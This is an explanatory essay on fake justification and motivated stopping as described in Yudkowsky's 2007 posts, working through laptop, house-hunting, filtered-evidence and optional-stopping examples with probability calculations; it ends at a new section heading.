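# Fake Justification and Motivated Stopping in Reasoning about What an Agent Values

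## What are fake justification and motivated stopping?

Fake justification and motivated stopping are two errors in how people make and explain choices. Someone gives a fake justification when the reason they offer for a choice isn't what led them to make it. Someone engages in motivated stopping when they stop looking for better options because they like the best one they have found so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, named both errors in the autumn of 2007, in short essays for the blog Overcoming Bias. The errors matter to the theory of agents because people usually learn what someone values from the reasons that person gives, and a reason that played no part in a choice is poor evidence of the values behind it.

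### The million-dollar laptop

In *Fake Justification*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a friend who has bought a gem-studded laptop for $1 million. When asked how to justify this while so many people have no laptop at all, the friend says the purchase creates jobs. The friend argues that the money goes to the laptop maker and its advertising agency, their staff spend it on meals and haircuts, the economy grows, and eventually many people can buy laptops of their own.

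But the same million would buy 5,000 laptops, at $200 each, from One Laptop per Child, a project that made cheap computers for children in poor countries. That purchase would also pay a manufacturer, whose workers would spend their wages in turn, so it would support employment in a similar way and give 5,000 people laptops as well. The effect on employment is therefore not a reason to prefer the first purchase, however much spending on luxuries helps the poor.

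A policy is a course of action, or a rule for choosing actions, that someone defends. The friend's policy is to buy the jewelled laptop. The stated criterion is the goal or principle that a person says the policy serves, in this case getting laptops to people who lack them. A search means generating options or gathering evidence, and comparing the results, before choosing. A search is a genuine optimisation if the searcher ranks the options by the stated criterion and could have ended up with a different option.

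The friend's defence compares the purchase only with buying nothing. Yudkowsky had criticized this habit some months earlier in *The Third Alternative* (2007), where he calls doing nothing the null policy. His example is a parent who defends the Santa Claus story because it gives children a sense of wonder and a motive to behave. Even if the story is better than the null policy, it may not be better than taking the children to watch a Space Shuttle launch or praising them when they behave well. Some readers fairly objected that a parent can tell the story and go to the launch too. That objection does not apply to the laptop example, since the friend can spend the million only once.

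Whether the friend's reason is real depends on what the friend wants for its own sake. Something an agent wants for its own sake is a terminal value, and something it wants for what it brings about is an instrumental value. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a man who wants to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. He wants to give her the drug only because he wants her to live. If he came to believe that it would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live just as much.

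Yudkowsky then writes the distinction down as a small decision system. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers: 1 if the sister lives, say, and 0 if she dies. The agent's beliefs enter separately, as the probability of each outcome o given each action a. The expected utility of an action is the sum over all outcomes of utility times probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

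The agent takes the action with the highest sum. If the sister has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives the drug. U contains the agent's terminal values, and penicillin is not one of them. The drug's value comes from the probabilities, so it rises and falls with the agent's beliefs about what the drug does.

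If U counts the people who have laptops, then any particular purchase matters to the friend only as a means, and the friend should immediately lose interest in the jewelled laptop on learning that the same money could equip 5,000 people. A friend who understands this and still defends the purchase probably has something else in U, such as owning a beautiful object. The friend need not be lying. On Yudkowsky's account, people keep no full record of how they came by their values and have to reconstruct it by asking what they would choose in one dilemma after another, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes.

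Yudkowsky invented the laptop and its owner, so the example shows what the error is but not how often people commit it. His other example in *Fake Justification* is more realistic. Some Christians who have stopped believing say that they still revere the Bible as literature. To justify this, a person would have to read a range of candidate books neutrally and see which was best. Yudkowsky allows that renown is a reasonable way to pick the candidates, so Shakespeare and the Bible might both make the list. But he says that nobody did this reading, and that these former believers were attached to the Bible before they came up with the literary reason.

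Several readers disliked this example, and two of their objections help clarify the concept. One commenter, nerdbound, argued that a book's place in history is part of its value as art. Yudkowsky granted that the Bible may be the most influential book ever written but denied that influence makes it good art. The charge of fake justification therefore needs a fixed criterion, because a search for the most influential book might well end with the Bible when a search for the best-written one might not. Someone who reveres the Bible but never carried out the search is still open to the charge, even if the search would have ended with the Bible. Another reader, Mark, proposed calling such reasons "proxy arguments". He argued that people raised as Christians have moral habits that it would be risky to disturb, and that many of them cannot put this into words, so they give a reason they can state.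 Such a reason still fits the definition of fake justification, because even on Mark's account it did not produce the choice, but he disputes that the choice was therefore foolish.

### The two boxes

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published a month earlier, illustrates the general pattern behind these examples with a parable. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. The outward signs are uncertain. Boxes with diamonds bear a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do, and some suspect that a box with a diamond is never shiny. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. He then fills in the space above with reasons: box B has a blue stamp, box A is shiny, and box B is lighter. He leaves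 out every sign that favours box A.

A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them by the laws of probability, and only then writes at the bottom of the page that box B has an 85 per cent probability of containing the diamond.

The two sheets agree about box B, and every line on the arguer's sheet may be true. But the inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, while the arguer would have changed his conclusion only if the owner of box A had bid more. The arguer's conclusion is therefore evidence of little besides who paid him.

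The bottom line is the conclusion, considered apart from the arguments written above it. The arguer's list is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence selected by someone who omits what points the other way. Rationalisation is finding reasons for a conclusion that one reached in some other way. A fake justification is a rationalisation that presents a policy as the result of a search by the stated criterion, when no such search took place. The friend with the laptop is both the owner of the box and the hired arguer. The friend decided on the purchase by thinking, in Yudkowsky's words, "Ooh, shiny", and added the jobs as reasons afterwards, too late to improve the decision.

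A bottom line reached this way can still be true. The diamond may well be in box B, and makers of luxury laptops do employ people. Yudkowsky warns against using the parable as a reply to any argument, because calling opponents clever arguers is also a way to keep whatever beliefs one started with.

### Cutting a search short

Unlike the clever arguer, who never looked for the diamond, most people choosing a house, a job or a charity do look for a while, but their searches can go wrong in another way. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that psychologists usually give their subjects a set of options and record which one they pick, whereas in ordinary life people have to come up with the options and decide when they have enough. A house buyer, for example, sees one house, then another, compares them, reconsiders how much she minds a long journey to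 work, picks the next house to visit, and at some point decides she has seen enough.

That last decision is open to bias, and Yudkowsky models the bias on a distinction he takes from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People hold conclusions they dislike to a higher standard than conclusions they like. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), trace the idea to work Gilovich published in 1991 and describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. The first standard is easy to meet because all but the most outlandish claims have some support, while the second is hard to meet because hardly any body of evidence is beyond criticism. The same evidence can therefore be enough for a person who likes the conclusion and too little for one who does not.

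According to Dawson and colleagues, people who ask the first question tend to cut their search for evidence short, while those who ask the second tend to be more thorough. Yudkowsky extends this from judging a claim to choosing among options. Motivated stopping is ending a real search early because the best answer so far is welcome, and motivated continuation is prolonging a search because that answer is unwelcome.

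Suppose the buyer loves a house with a large garden, an hour and a half from her office. After three viewings she says she has seen enough, although two cheaper houses near the office are open for viewing that afternoon. Or suppose the best house so far is next door to her parents-in-law, and she now thinks it would be rash to decide before spring, when more houses will come on the market. Yudkowsky suspects motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion and leaves out evidence that would be quick and easy to gather, as in the first case. He suspects motivated continuation when someone dislikes the way the evidence leans and calls for more evidence that is slow and difficult to gather, as in the second.

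"Motivated" is ambiguous, since the wish to get the answer right is also a motive. Kunda (1990), a review of research on motivated reasoning, distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate to the problem, while people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Yudkowsky's two errors involve directional goals. A house buyer makes no mistake if she stops early, after two viewings, because a third is unlikely to be worth the effort.

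### Where the two errors part and meet

Yudkowsky separates fake justification from motivated stopping by asking whether there was any search. The house buyer visited three houses, and she might have taken the second if it had been lovelier than the one with the garden. The friend with the laptop didn't compare any options. Calling this motivated stopping, Yudkowsky writes, "would imply that there was a search carried out in the first place."

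The line is harder to find in practice because people who have to defend a choice often do consider some alternatives. Yudkowsky thinks most of these reviews are token inspections, which he compares to free elections in a one-party state. A review counts as a search if it could have changed the choice, regardless of how long it is, how many options it covers, or how late it comes. If the friend compared ways of getting laptops to people tonight, and was ready to return the jewelled one, that would be a genuine search.

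One person can also commit both errors over the same policy. *The Third Alternative* describes someone looking for an altruistic policy. The first one she finds would help others at some cost to herself, so she keeps looking and tells herself that she wants a greater benefit for them. The next has some defensible benefit and also suits her, and she stops there. This is motivated continuation followed by motivated stopping. If she later presents the policy as the one that does the most good, she is claiming to have finished a search for the most beneficial policy when she didn't, which is close to what the friend with the laptop did.

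A ready reason can also prevent the search from starting, because someone who can already name a benefit of her policy feels no need to look for a policy with a larger one. If she wants to defend what she is already doing, she may even have cause to avoid looking, since a better alternative would weaken her defense. She would welcome that alternative if she wanted to help. Yudkowsky advises people to be wary if they notice they are arguing that a policy is defensible, or better than nothing, when the question was whether it is the best available.

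### The order of the posts

The examples of laptops and house-hunting laid the groundwork for an argument about machines. GreaterWrong (2007), which mirrors the posts, dates *The Bottom Line* to 28 September, *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* to 28 October and *Fake Justification* to 1 November. Yudkowsky's own references date the last post to 31 October. Both dates are right because GreaterWrong records the time as 3:57 a.m. Universal Time, when it was still the previous evening in the United States.

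In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, from the first week of December, Yudkowsky explains that he wrote the posts because he kept meeting people who believed they knew the one simple utility function that anyone needs to program into a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, for everything to turn out well. He had meant to answer them right after *Fake Justification*, but first he wanted a real case of people misjudging what a simple criterion implies, and he chose one from the history of evolutionary biology. That required an introduction to evolution, which grew into several posts, and he then found that he also needed to explain terminal and instrumental values. The answer, *Fake Utility Functions*, appeared on 6 December, five weeks late. In it Yudkowsky argues that human values do not reduce to a single principle, and he makes both of his charges against an opponent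 who holds that a machine built to maximise complexity would protect a mother's love for her children because that love is complex. He replies that a machine searching for complexity would keep looking for anything more complex, and that the opponent did not arrive at the policy by searching for complexity.

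## Why does a reason found after the decision not make the decision better?

Someone who calls a justification fake is making a claim about how the choice was made, and it is not obvious why that history should matter. If buying the jewelled laptop does create jobs, the friend may fairly ask what is wrong with saying so afterwards.

Yudkowsky argues that reasons added after a conclusion is fixed cannot make it more accurate, because they come too late to affect the process that produced it. A thermometer is a good guide to the temperature because it would have shown a different number on a colder day. Similarly, a conclusion is a good guide to the facts only to the extent that the process behind it would have led to a different conclusion if the facts had been different. Yudkowsky applies this to actions too, since only what really determines a person's actions can affect how well they serve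 her goals.

One of his examples is a driver whose brakes squeal and who does not want to pay for new ones. The driver can look for reasons why the car might not need fixing, but the decision came from a rule of never making expensive repairs, so the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is. Suppose 100 drivers hear the squeal, 40 of them have dangerous brakes, and all 100 leave the brakes alone because of the cost. If they then write down reasons why their brakes are probably fine, 40 of them are still driving dangerous cars.

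Now suppose that all 100 take their cars to a mechanic who catches 90% of dangerous brakes, and that they are willing to pay for any repairs he recommends. The number of dangerous cars falls from 40 to 4. This visit also comes after the decision, but it helps because it can reverse the decision, as a genuine search must be able to do. Yudkowsky thinks that people greatly overestimate how likely they are to change their minds. He offers no measurement and remarks only that so many open-minded people should change their beliefs more often.

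Many reviews fall somewhere in between. A builder hopes to finish a job in 40 days, but her records of similar jobs suggest 60. After reading them, she promises 50. Her hope still influences the estimate, but the review has moved it halfway from 40 to 60, and another review may move it further.

An early reader of *Fake Justification*, writing as Selfreferencing, asked whether people have a duty to expose every view to criticism that could overturn it. The reader suspected that a universal duty would undermine Yudkowsky's own belief in the rules of probability, and that a narrower one would need an arbitrary boundary. The causal argument doesn't depend on either duty. It covers what must happen for a later reason to improve a decision, but leaves open whether a given decision is worth that effort.

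### What an advocate's evidence is worth

The friend's talk about jobs cannot improve a purchase already made, but someone else deciding how to spend a million dollars might learn something from it. How much she can learn depends on how the friend chose what to tell her.

Yudkowsky explains why with the example of a biased coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on why the speaker reported those flips.

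The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of hearing a statement if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds one started with by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A single head that one sees for oneself has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 1/3, which is 2, or one bit of evidence. Yudkowsky does not work out the figures for the three reported heads, but they are easy to calculate for particular speakers:

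| How the speaker chooses what to report | Likelihood ratio for a coin that favours heads | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picks three flips before looking, then says how they fell | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Looks at all ten flips, then names three heads at random | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Names every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The first speaker would have reported tails if the three flips had been tails, so each head counts in full, and 2 × 2 × 2 is 8. The second speaker only needs to find three heads among ten flips. A coin that favours heads produces them 99.7 per cent of the time, but a coin that favours tails also produces them 70 per cent of the time, so the announcement is weak evidence of which coin it is. Although the third speaker mentioned only heads, the seven unmentioned flips must have been tails, and three heads and seven tails are strong evidence for the coin that favours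 tails.

The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens the second door to show an empty room. Whether she should switch to the third door depends on how the host decides what to open. Suppose he always opens an empty room that she did not pick, and chooses at random when there are two. He would then certainly open the second door if the money were behind the third, but only half the time if it were behind the first, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of switching. If he always opens the second door whatever is behind it, the odds are even. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the door with the money, she should certainly stay. Yudkowsky concludes that one should reason from the host's choice to open that door as well as from what was behind it.

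We can treat the arguer hired to sell box B in the same way, as long as we keep his conclusion separate from the facts he cites. If he would have announced that the diamond was in box B no matter where it was, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions. The hiring itself may be weak evidence for box B if owners who expect a good case are readier to hire an advocate, or weak evidence against it if owners who fear for their box bid more. A convincing case may also be evidence for its conclusion. If an arguer can build one for 90 per cent of true conclusions and 60 per cent of false ones, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

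The blue stamp is different because it is on the box no matter who mentions it. Suppose the stamp doubles the odds that the diamond is in box B. A listener who knows nothing else should move from even odds to 2 to 1, but she should also ask what the arguer left out. If there are 30 independent signs of the same strength, 15 on each side, counting them all leaves the odds even. But a listener who hears only the 15 that favour box B, and multiplies them together as if she had picked them at random, will reach odds of more than 30,000 to 1.

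If she knows that there are ten signs and that the arguer will mention every one that helps him, then when he mentions only three, she can infer that the other seven point to box A. The odds are again 16 to 1 against him. *Biased information as anti-information* models this effect more generally by treating each argument as a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the listener is trying to estimate. A draw below the centre would normally lower her estimate, but it can raise it if she knows that someone has held back some of the draws. A person who becomes more confident in her view after hearing a weak argument against it may therefore be reasoning well, if she had good reason to expect a stronger one.

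Courts address the problem by using two advocates. Each has a motive to present what the other omits, so in theory the court sees everything. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. He trusts it less for problems with many sides, where neither advocate may have a motive to mention the right answer.

### The amazing coincidence

The friend with the laptop might also concede that the purchase began as an impulse, but say that the goal is now to get laptops to the poor and that, on reflection, the jewelled laptop is the best way to do it. Yudkowsky calls this an "amazing coincidence" and compares the impulse to a roll of the dice. Dice would probably not have picked the best option, and neither would any other process unrelated to that goal.

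Suppose there are 100 ways to spend the money, and the impulse is unrelated to the criterion, so the impulsive choice has a 1 per cent chance of being the best. If an advocate would call that choice the best whether or not it was, the advocate's argument leaves the chance at 1 per cent.

Now suppose the friend searches honestly, and concludes that the option is best 90 per cent of the time when it is and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. Among 10,000 impulsive choices like this one, 100 are best, and the friend endorses 90 of them. The friend also endorses 495 of the 9,900 that are not best. So only 90 of the 585 endorsements are right, or about 15 per cent. An endorsement multiplies the odds that the choice is best by 18, but the friend is still probably wrong.

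An error rate of 5 per cent is high for a search that compares all 100 options with one another. If such a search finds the best option 90 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it will pick any particular wrong option only about once in a thousand tries. If this search ranks an impulsive choice first, that choice has a 90 per cent chance of being the best. The 5 per cent figure fits a reviewer who looks only at the option she already has and asks whether it seems good enough to be the best, since many merely good options will pass.

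The friend could also deny that impulse and criterion are unrelated. A hungry traveller who chooses a restaurant by smell has not compared menus, but the smell of a kitchen is some guide to its food. If following impulse raises the prior chance of making the best choice from 1 to 10 per cent, then 1,000 of the 10,000 choices are best, and the honest search endorses 900 of them, along with 450 of the 9,000 that are not. Its endorsement is now right about 67 per cent of the time, while the advocate's still leaves the chance at 10 per cent. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how closely the impulse follows the criterion. Yudkowsky settles this for the laptop by calling the two processes unrelated, but a person accused of fake justification can fairly ask for an argument that they are.

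But even when two criteria are correlated, the same option is less likely to be best by both than one might think. Tall people tend to be heavier, yet the tallest person in a town is seldom the heaviest, because many others are nearly as tall and one of them probably has a heavier build. Trade-offs at the extremes can make a shared best option even less likely. A bigger engine makes a car both faster and better at towing, but the designers of the fastest cars strip out weight and leave off the tow bar.

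For two options whose scores follow bell curves with correlation r, the chance that the same one wins on both criteria is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is one half when the criteria are unrelated and two thirds when r is 0.5. As more options join the comparison, the chance falls towards zero for any correlation short of a perfect one. The coincidence is therefore least surprising when there are few options, when the two criteria nearly agree, or when one option is so far ahead of the rest that it wins on almost any measure.

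Effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work, call this kind of coincidence suspicious convergence. The typical case is a donor who has long supported a charity that helps poor people today. She becomes persuaded that the welfare of distant generations matters far more, and then concludes that her old charity is also the best way to help them. She points to some benefit the charity might have for the future and says that any more direct attempt to help future people is speculative. But her charity's effect on the distant future is speculative too, and she has not compared it with the alternatives. It would be much easier to believe that the charity is good by both standards than that it is the best by both, because most things that are good for people now are probably also fairly good for their descendants.

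She might answer that she knows the charity from the inside and supports it because she has seen what it achieves. If so, her attachment is correlated with the charity's merits, and her choice deserves a higher prior than one made at random. However, she has seen the good the charity does now, which is weaker evidence of its effect on people centuries away.

### The genetic fallacy

All of this means judging a conclusion partly by where it came from, which many logic textbooks list as a mistake called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. It would be a fallacy to infer from this that her position is wrong, or to infer that it is right if taking it had lost her campaign money. Whether a belief is true depends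 on its content. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is there, even if the believer got it from a blow to the head.

But Klement thinks the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. If a process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones, we have good reason to accept a belief that came from it. If the process is merely haphazard, we don't have a reason to reject the belief. For example, a toy fortune-telling ball that answers yes or no at random is right half the time, so learning that someone relied on it removes a reason to believe the answer without giving us a reason to disbelieve it. A belief's origin alone can show that the belief is probably false only if the process is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

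This does not refute the coincidence argument, even though a love of shiny objects is a haphazard guide to the needs of the poor, because calling an option the best is a much stronger claim than answering yes to a yes-or-no question. A random process is right half the time when there are two possible answers and one time in a hundred when there are a hundred. Once we learn that the friend chose haphazardly, we are back to the chance the option had of being best before anyone argued for it, which is very low among a hundred options. So the choice is probably wrong, as Yudkowsky says, but only because most options are not the best one. The argument has little force against a modest conclusion, such as that the purchase did somebody some good.

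Klement also observes that people seldom know for certain what caused a belief, even one of their own, and usually have to infer the cause by asking what would best explain the belief. So a charge of fake justification is usually a hypothesis about what caused someone's belief. For example, Yudkowsky says that former believers never compared the Bible with other books, and a believer who did would be a counterexample.

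Defenders of the textbook rule distinguish how someone first came by an idea (discovery) from how well the evidence supports it (justification). The usual example is August Kekulé, the nineteenth-century chemist who reportedly saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky accepts both the distinction and the example. He says that a belief's original cause is different from its current support, and that chemists have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the idea's origin no longer matters.

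The example fits the causal argument. The experiments came after the dream, but they could have counted against the ring, and chemists would then have given it up. They believe in the ring today because of the experiments, and the dream only supplied a candidate to test. No comparable test could have reversed the choice of laptop. Yudkowsky thinks that origins still deserve attention when the evidence is less clear. For example, someone who cannot search through millions of chess positions can still trust a chess computer's move because she knows how the program chooses its moves. He recommends particular suspicion when a person has rejected the source of many of her ideas but still finds that all of them were right. He also passes on the programmer Hal Finney's suggestion to call the legitimate use of origins the "genetic heuristic".

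In "Bulverism", a 1940s essay reprinted in *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis complains that people argue in the wrong order. They assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight on to explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis names the habit after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy heard his mother answer his father's point about geometry by telling him that he only said it because he was a man. Lewis gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Nobody can find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying the man's psychology, since some of the things people wish for are true. The only way is to check the sum. If it is wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake, but if it is right, they are irrelevant.

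Lewis is right when someone can do the sum, and the causal argument leads to the same advice, because working through the figures is a new search that could overturn the answer. Lewis even shares the argument's main premise, since he distinguishes reasons from ordinary causes and holds that a belief which ordinary causes can fully explain is worthless. But a bank balance is unusually easy to check. Comparing 100 charities might take a year, and a donor who has to give this month must decide how far to trust the people who recommend them. It is relevant to her that one of these people would have recommended the same charity whatever it achieved.

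Lewis also points out that both sides can use Bulver's method. A sceptic can say that comfortable clergymen had every motive to promise the poor a reward in heaven, and a Christian can answer that modern people have every motive to deny a judgement after death. Neither remark helps settle whether Christianity is true. Yudkowsky's warning about calling opponents clever arguers applies here too. His reason is that an advocate may leave out evidence for the other side, but a person annoyed by a contrary argument has usually taken a side already and knows the best evidence for it. She has no reason to assume that there is more evidence for her side that she hasn't seen, so the stamp on box B should count against her view. A person needs to be on guard when hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only.

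Lewis and Klement both ask whether a belief is true, but the origin of a choice bears directly on what someone values. The politician adopted her position on gun control because of a study of the voters, and would have adopted the opposite one if the study had come out the other way. Her position is therefore good evidence that she wants to win the election and almost no evidence that she cares about guns, even if it is correct and her speeches contain excellent arguments for it.

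## How does the choice of when to stop bias a search?

Unlike the politician with the voter study, who never looked into gun control at all, a house buyer searches and has to stop at some point. To say that the buyer stopped too early, we need to know when an unbiased buyer would have stopped.

### Stopping without a motive

The basic rule is to keep looking as long as the expected gain from one more look exceeds its cost. Suppose the best house the buyer has seen is worth $10,000 more to her than its price. Another house has a 20 per cent chance of being worth $20,000 more than its price, and is otherwise worth no more than its price. Viewing it would cost her $1,000 in travel, fees and lost work. She has a 20 per cent chance of gaining $10,000 over the first house, so the expected gain from the viewing is $2,000. She should go, even though she likes the first house and the second will probably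 be a worse deal.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extends this to a choice among many different options. He imagines Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each contains an unknown reward and costs something to open, and she can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, which is how good her best find would have to be for opening that box to be just barely not worth it. If we ignore delays, z is the number that satisfies

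c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of opening the box, x is the unknown reward, and E is the average over everything the box might contain. For the risky house, 0.2 × (20,000 − z) must equal 1,000, so z is $15,000. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once her best find exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

Suppose the buyer has seen nothing yet and can also view a safer house, which is equally likely to be worth $10,000 or $6,000 more than its price. Its average is $8,000, twice that of the risky house, but its reservation price is lower, at $8,000. She should still view the risky house first, because if it turns out well she can skip the safe one. If she starts with the safe house, she will want to see the risky one whatever she finds. Viewing the risky house first earns her $8,600 on average after viewing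 costs, compared with $8,400 for the other order.

Under the rule, a buyer whose best house so far is worth $10,000 stops too early, by her own criterion, if she could still view one with a reservation price of $15,000. If her best house is worth $16,000 and she views the other one anyway, she continues too long. In either case she may have miscalculated, or she may have a motive that her criterion leaves out, such as a wish to live far from her parents-in-law. But a falling standard is no sign of bias. She views the most promising houses first, so she may be right to accept a house in June that she would have passed over in March.

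Weitzman assumes that Pandora knows the odds for each box, learns nothing about one box from another, and can always go back to an earlier find. But house buyers learn about the market as they search, and they can lose a house to another buyer. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people usually cannot work out the best policy in such conditions. Instead they satisfice, meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. This can even be optimal, since Weitzman's rule when all the boxes are alike is to take the first reward above their common reservation price.

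Satisficing is therefore a legitimate reason to stop early, provided that the standard reflects what more searching is likely to find. The buyer can say that her house is good enough, but not that it is the best available. But sensible buyers also revise their standards as they search. If she decides that a long commute is tolerable just after seeing a lovely garden an hour and a half from her office, she may have learned how much gardens cost closer to town, or she may simply want that house.

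### A biased case

The same problem arises when someone gathers evidence about a single question. Suppose a woman wants a claim to be true, and it is initially as likely to be true as false. Each piece of evidence points towards the truth with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Starting from zero, she adds one to her score for each piece in favour of the claim and subtracts one for each piece against. She accepts the claim as soon as the score reaches 1 but rejects it only at −5, because she holds the unwelcome answer to a higher standard. She counts every piece fairly, so any bias comes from when she stops.

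Her score moves up and down like the money of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time, and mathematicians call the formula for where it ends up the gambler's-ruin formula. Let p be the probability that the next piece favours the claim, and let r be (1 − p)/p. If she accepts at a lead of a and rejects at a deficit of b, then

P(accept) = (1 − r^b) / (1 − r^(a+b))

provided that p is not exactly one half. To derive it, write h(k) for her chance of eventually accepting when her score is k. The next piece takes her to k + 1 or k − 1, so h(k) = p × h(k + 1) + (1 − p) × h(k − 1). Rearranging this shows that each rise in h, from one score to the next, is r times the rise before it. The rises from −b up to a must add to 1, and the first b of them add to h(0), which is her chance of accepting at the start.

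If the claim is false, p is 0.4 and r is 1.5. With a = 1 and b = 5, the formula gives 6.59/10.39, or about 63 per cent. With limits of three each way it gives 2.375/10.39, or about 23 per cent. Other limits make it possible to separate the effect of stopping early from that of continuing too long:

| Accepts at a lead of | Rejects at a deficit of | Accepts a false claim | Right overall | Average pieces of evidence |
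|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 23% | 77% | 8.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 58% | 65% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 27% | 82% | 12.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 63% | 66% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 31% | 69% | 3.8 |

Most of the false acceptances come from motivated stopping. Lowering the limit for acceptance from three to one raises false acceptances from 23 to 58 per cent, while raising the limit for rejection from three to five raises them only to 27 per cent. Motivated continuation alone makes her right more often, since she gathers more evidence, but she is slower to accept bad news and needs 14 pieces of evidence on average, instead of 8, to reach a verdict when the claim is false.

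She also cannot defend limits of one and five as a way to save effort, because with limits of two each way she would be right more often and need less evidence.

Unequal limits can still be reasonable when one mistake is worse than the other. A doctor should need less evidence to order a second scan than to send a patient home, because missing a tumour does more harm than an unnecessary scan. The limits in the example are biased because they depend on which answer she wants.

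### Is she misled?

Although she accepts 63 per cent of false claims, she makes no mistake if she stops at a lead of one and says that the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. Suppose she investigates 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. She accepts 952 of the true ones and 635 of the false ones, so 60 per cent of the claims she accepts are true. That matches how confident she should be at a lead of one, since a single piece of evidence moves even odds to 0.6/0.4, or 3 to 2.

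When she rejects a claim, at a deficit of five, she should give it a 12 per cent chance of being true, and about 12 per cent of the claims she rejects are true. Out of 100 claims, 50 of them true, she accepts about 79 and rejects about 21. Sixty per cent of 79 plus 12 per cent of 21 is about 50, the number of true claims. If she reports her probabilities correctly, no choice of stopping point can make her too optimistic on average.

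She goes wrong if she treats the question as settled, because she then believes 79 of the 100 claims outright, and about 32 of those are false. She may also miss evidence well worth collecting. Suppose the right answer is worth $1,000 to her and each piece of evidence costs $5. If she continues from a lead of one until she reaches a lead or a deficit of three, her chance of being right rises from 60 to 77 per cent. That gain is worth about $171, and the seven or so extra pieces cost about $36. If each piece cost $100, the same plan would cost more than $700, and it would be better to stop and report 60 per cent confidence.

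In this case, weighing one more look against the effort it takes gives the wrong answer. When her preferred option leads by one, the next piece of evidence can at worst bring her back to even. It can't give her a reason to switch by itself, so its expected gain is zero, but several pieces together can change her choice. Weitzman's Pandora can consider one box at a time because each box is a separate option, whereas pieces of evidence about one question add up. So even if one more study wouldn't change her mind, that may be a bad reason to stop.

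### The dispute over optional stopping

Statisticians have long argued about optional stopping, the practice of letting the results so far decide when an experiment ends. A conventional significance test calculates how often results at least as extreme would turn up if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly report an effect if that figure is below 5 per cent. The figure depends on the plan for stopping. Suppose someone flips a coin 12 times and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. If she had planned to flip 12 times, a fair coin would give at least 9 heads 7.3 per cent of the time. If she had planned to flip until the third tail, a fair coin would take at least 12 flips only 3.3 per cent of the time, so the same flips count as significant only under the second plan.

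An experimenter who can stop at will can make a false positive more likely. If she checks her results after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, she will report an effect about 19 per cent of the time even when none exists. Because lucky streaks can occur anywhere in a random series, one reader of *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* wanted experimenters testing psychic powers to fix the number of trials in advance and keep all the results.

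Many Bayesians reply that the plan doesn't change what the flips show about the coin. A coin with a given bias produces that sequence with the same probability whatever she intended, so the likelihood ratios are the same. The two sides are asking different questions, since the woman's 63 per cent is an error rate that depends on her limits, while her 60 per cent is a degree of belief that depends only on the evidence she has seen.

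But the Bayesian reply holds only for someone who has the evidence itself. A friend who hears only that she looked into the claim and accepted it needs to know her limits to judge how likely the claim is. If someone with limits of three each way accepts the claim, it is 77 per cent likely to be true, but if she accepts it with her limits, it is only 60 per cent likely.

In 1901, Mario Lazzarini reported an estimate of π that was correct to six decimal places. He had repeatedly dropped a needle on a surface ruled with parallel lines and counted how often it crossed one. Another reader, whose favourite example this was, thinks Lazzarini worked in batches of a size that could yield the fraction 355/113, which is very close to π, and stopped when he got it. He reported 1,808 crossings in 3,408 throws. One more crossing would have changed his estimate from 3.1416 to 3.1399, so anyone with the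 counts can see that they cannot determine π to six places, whatever he intended.

### Fisher and the cigarettes

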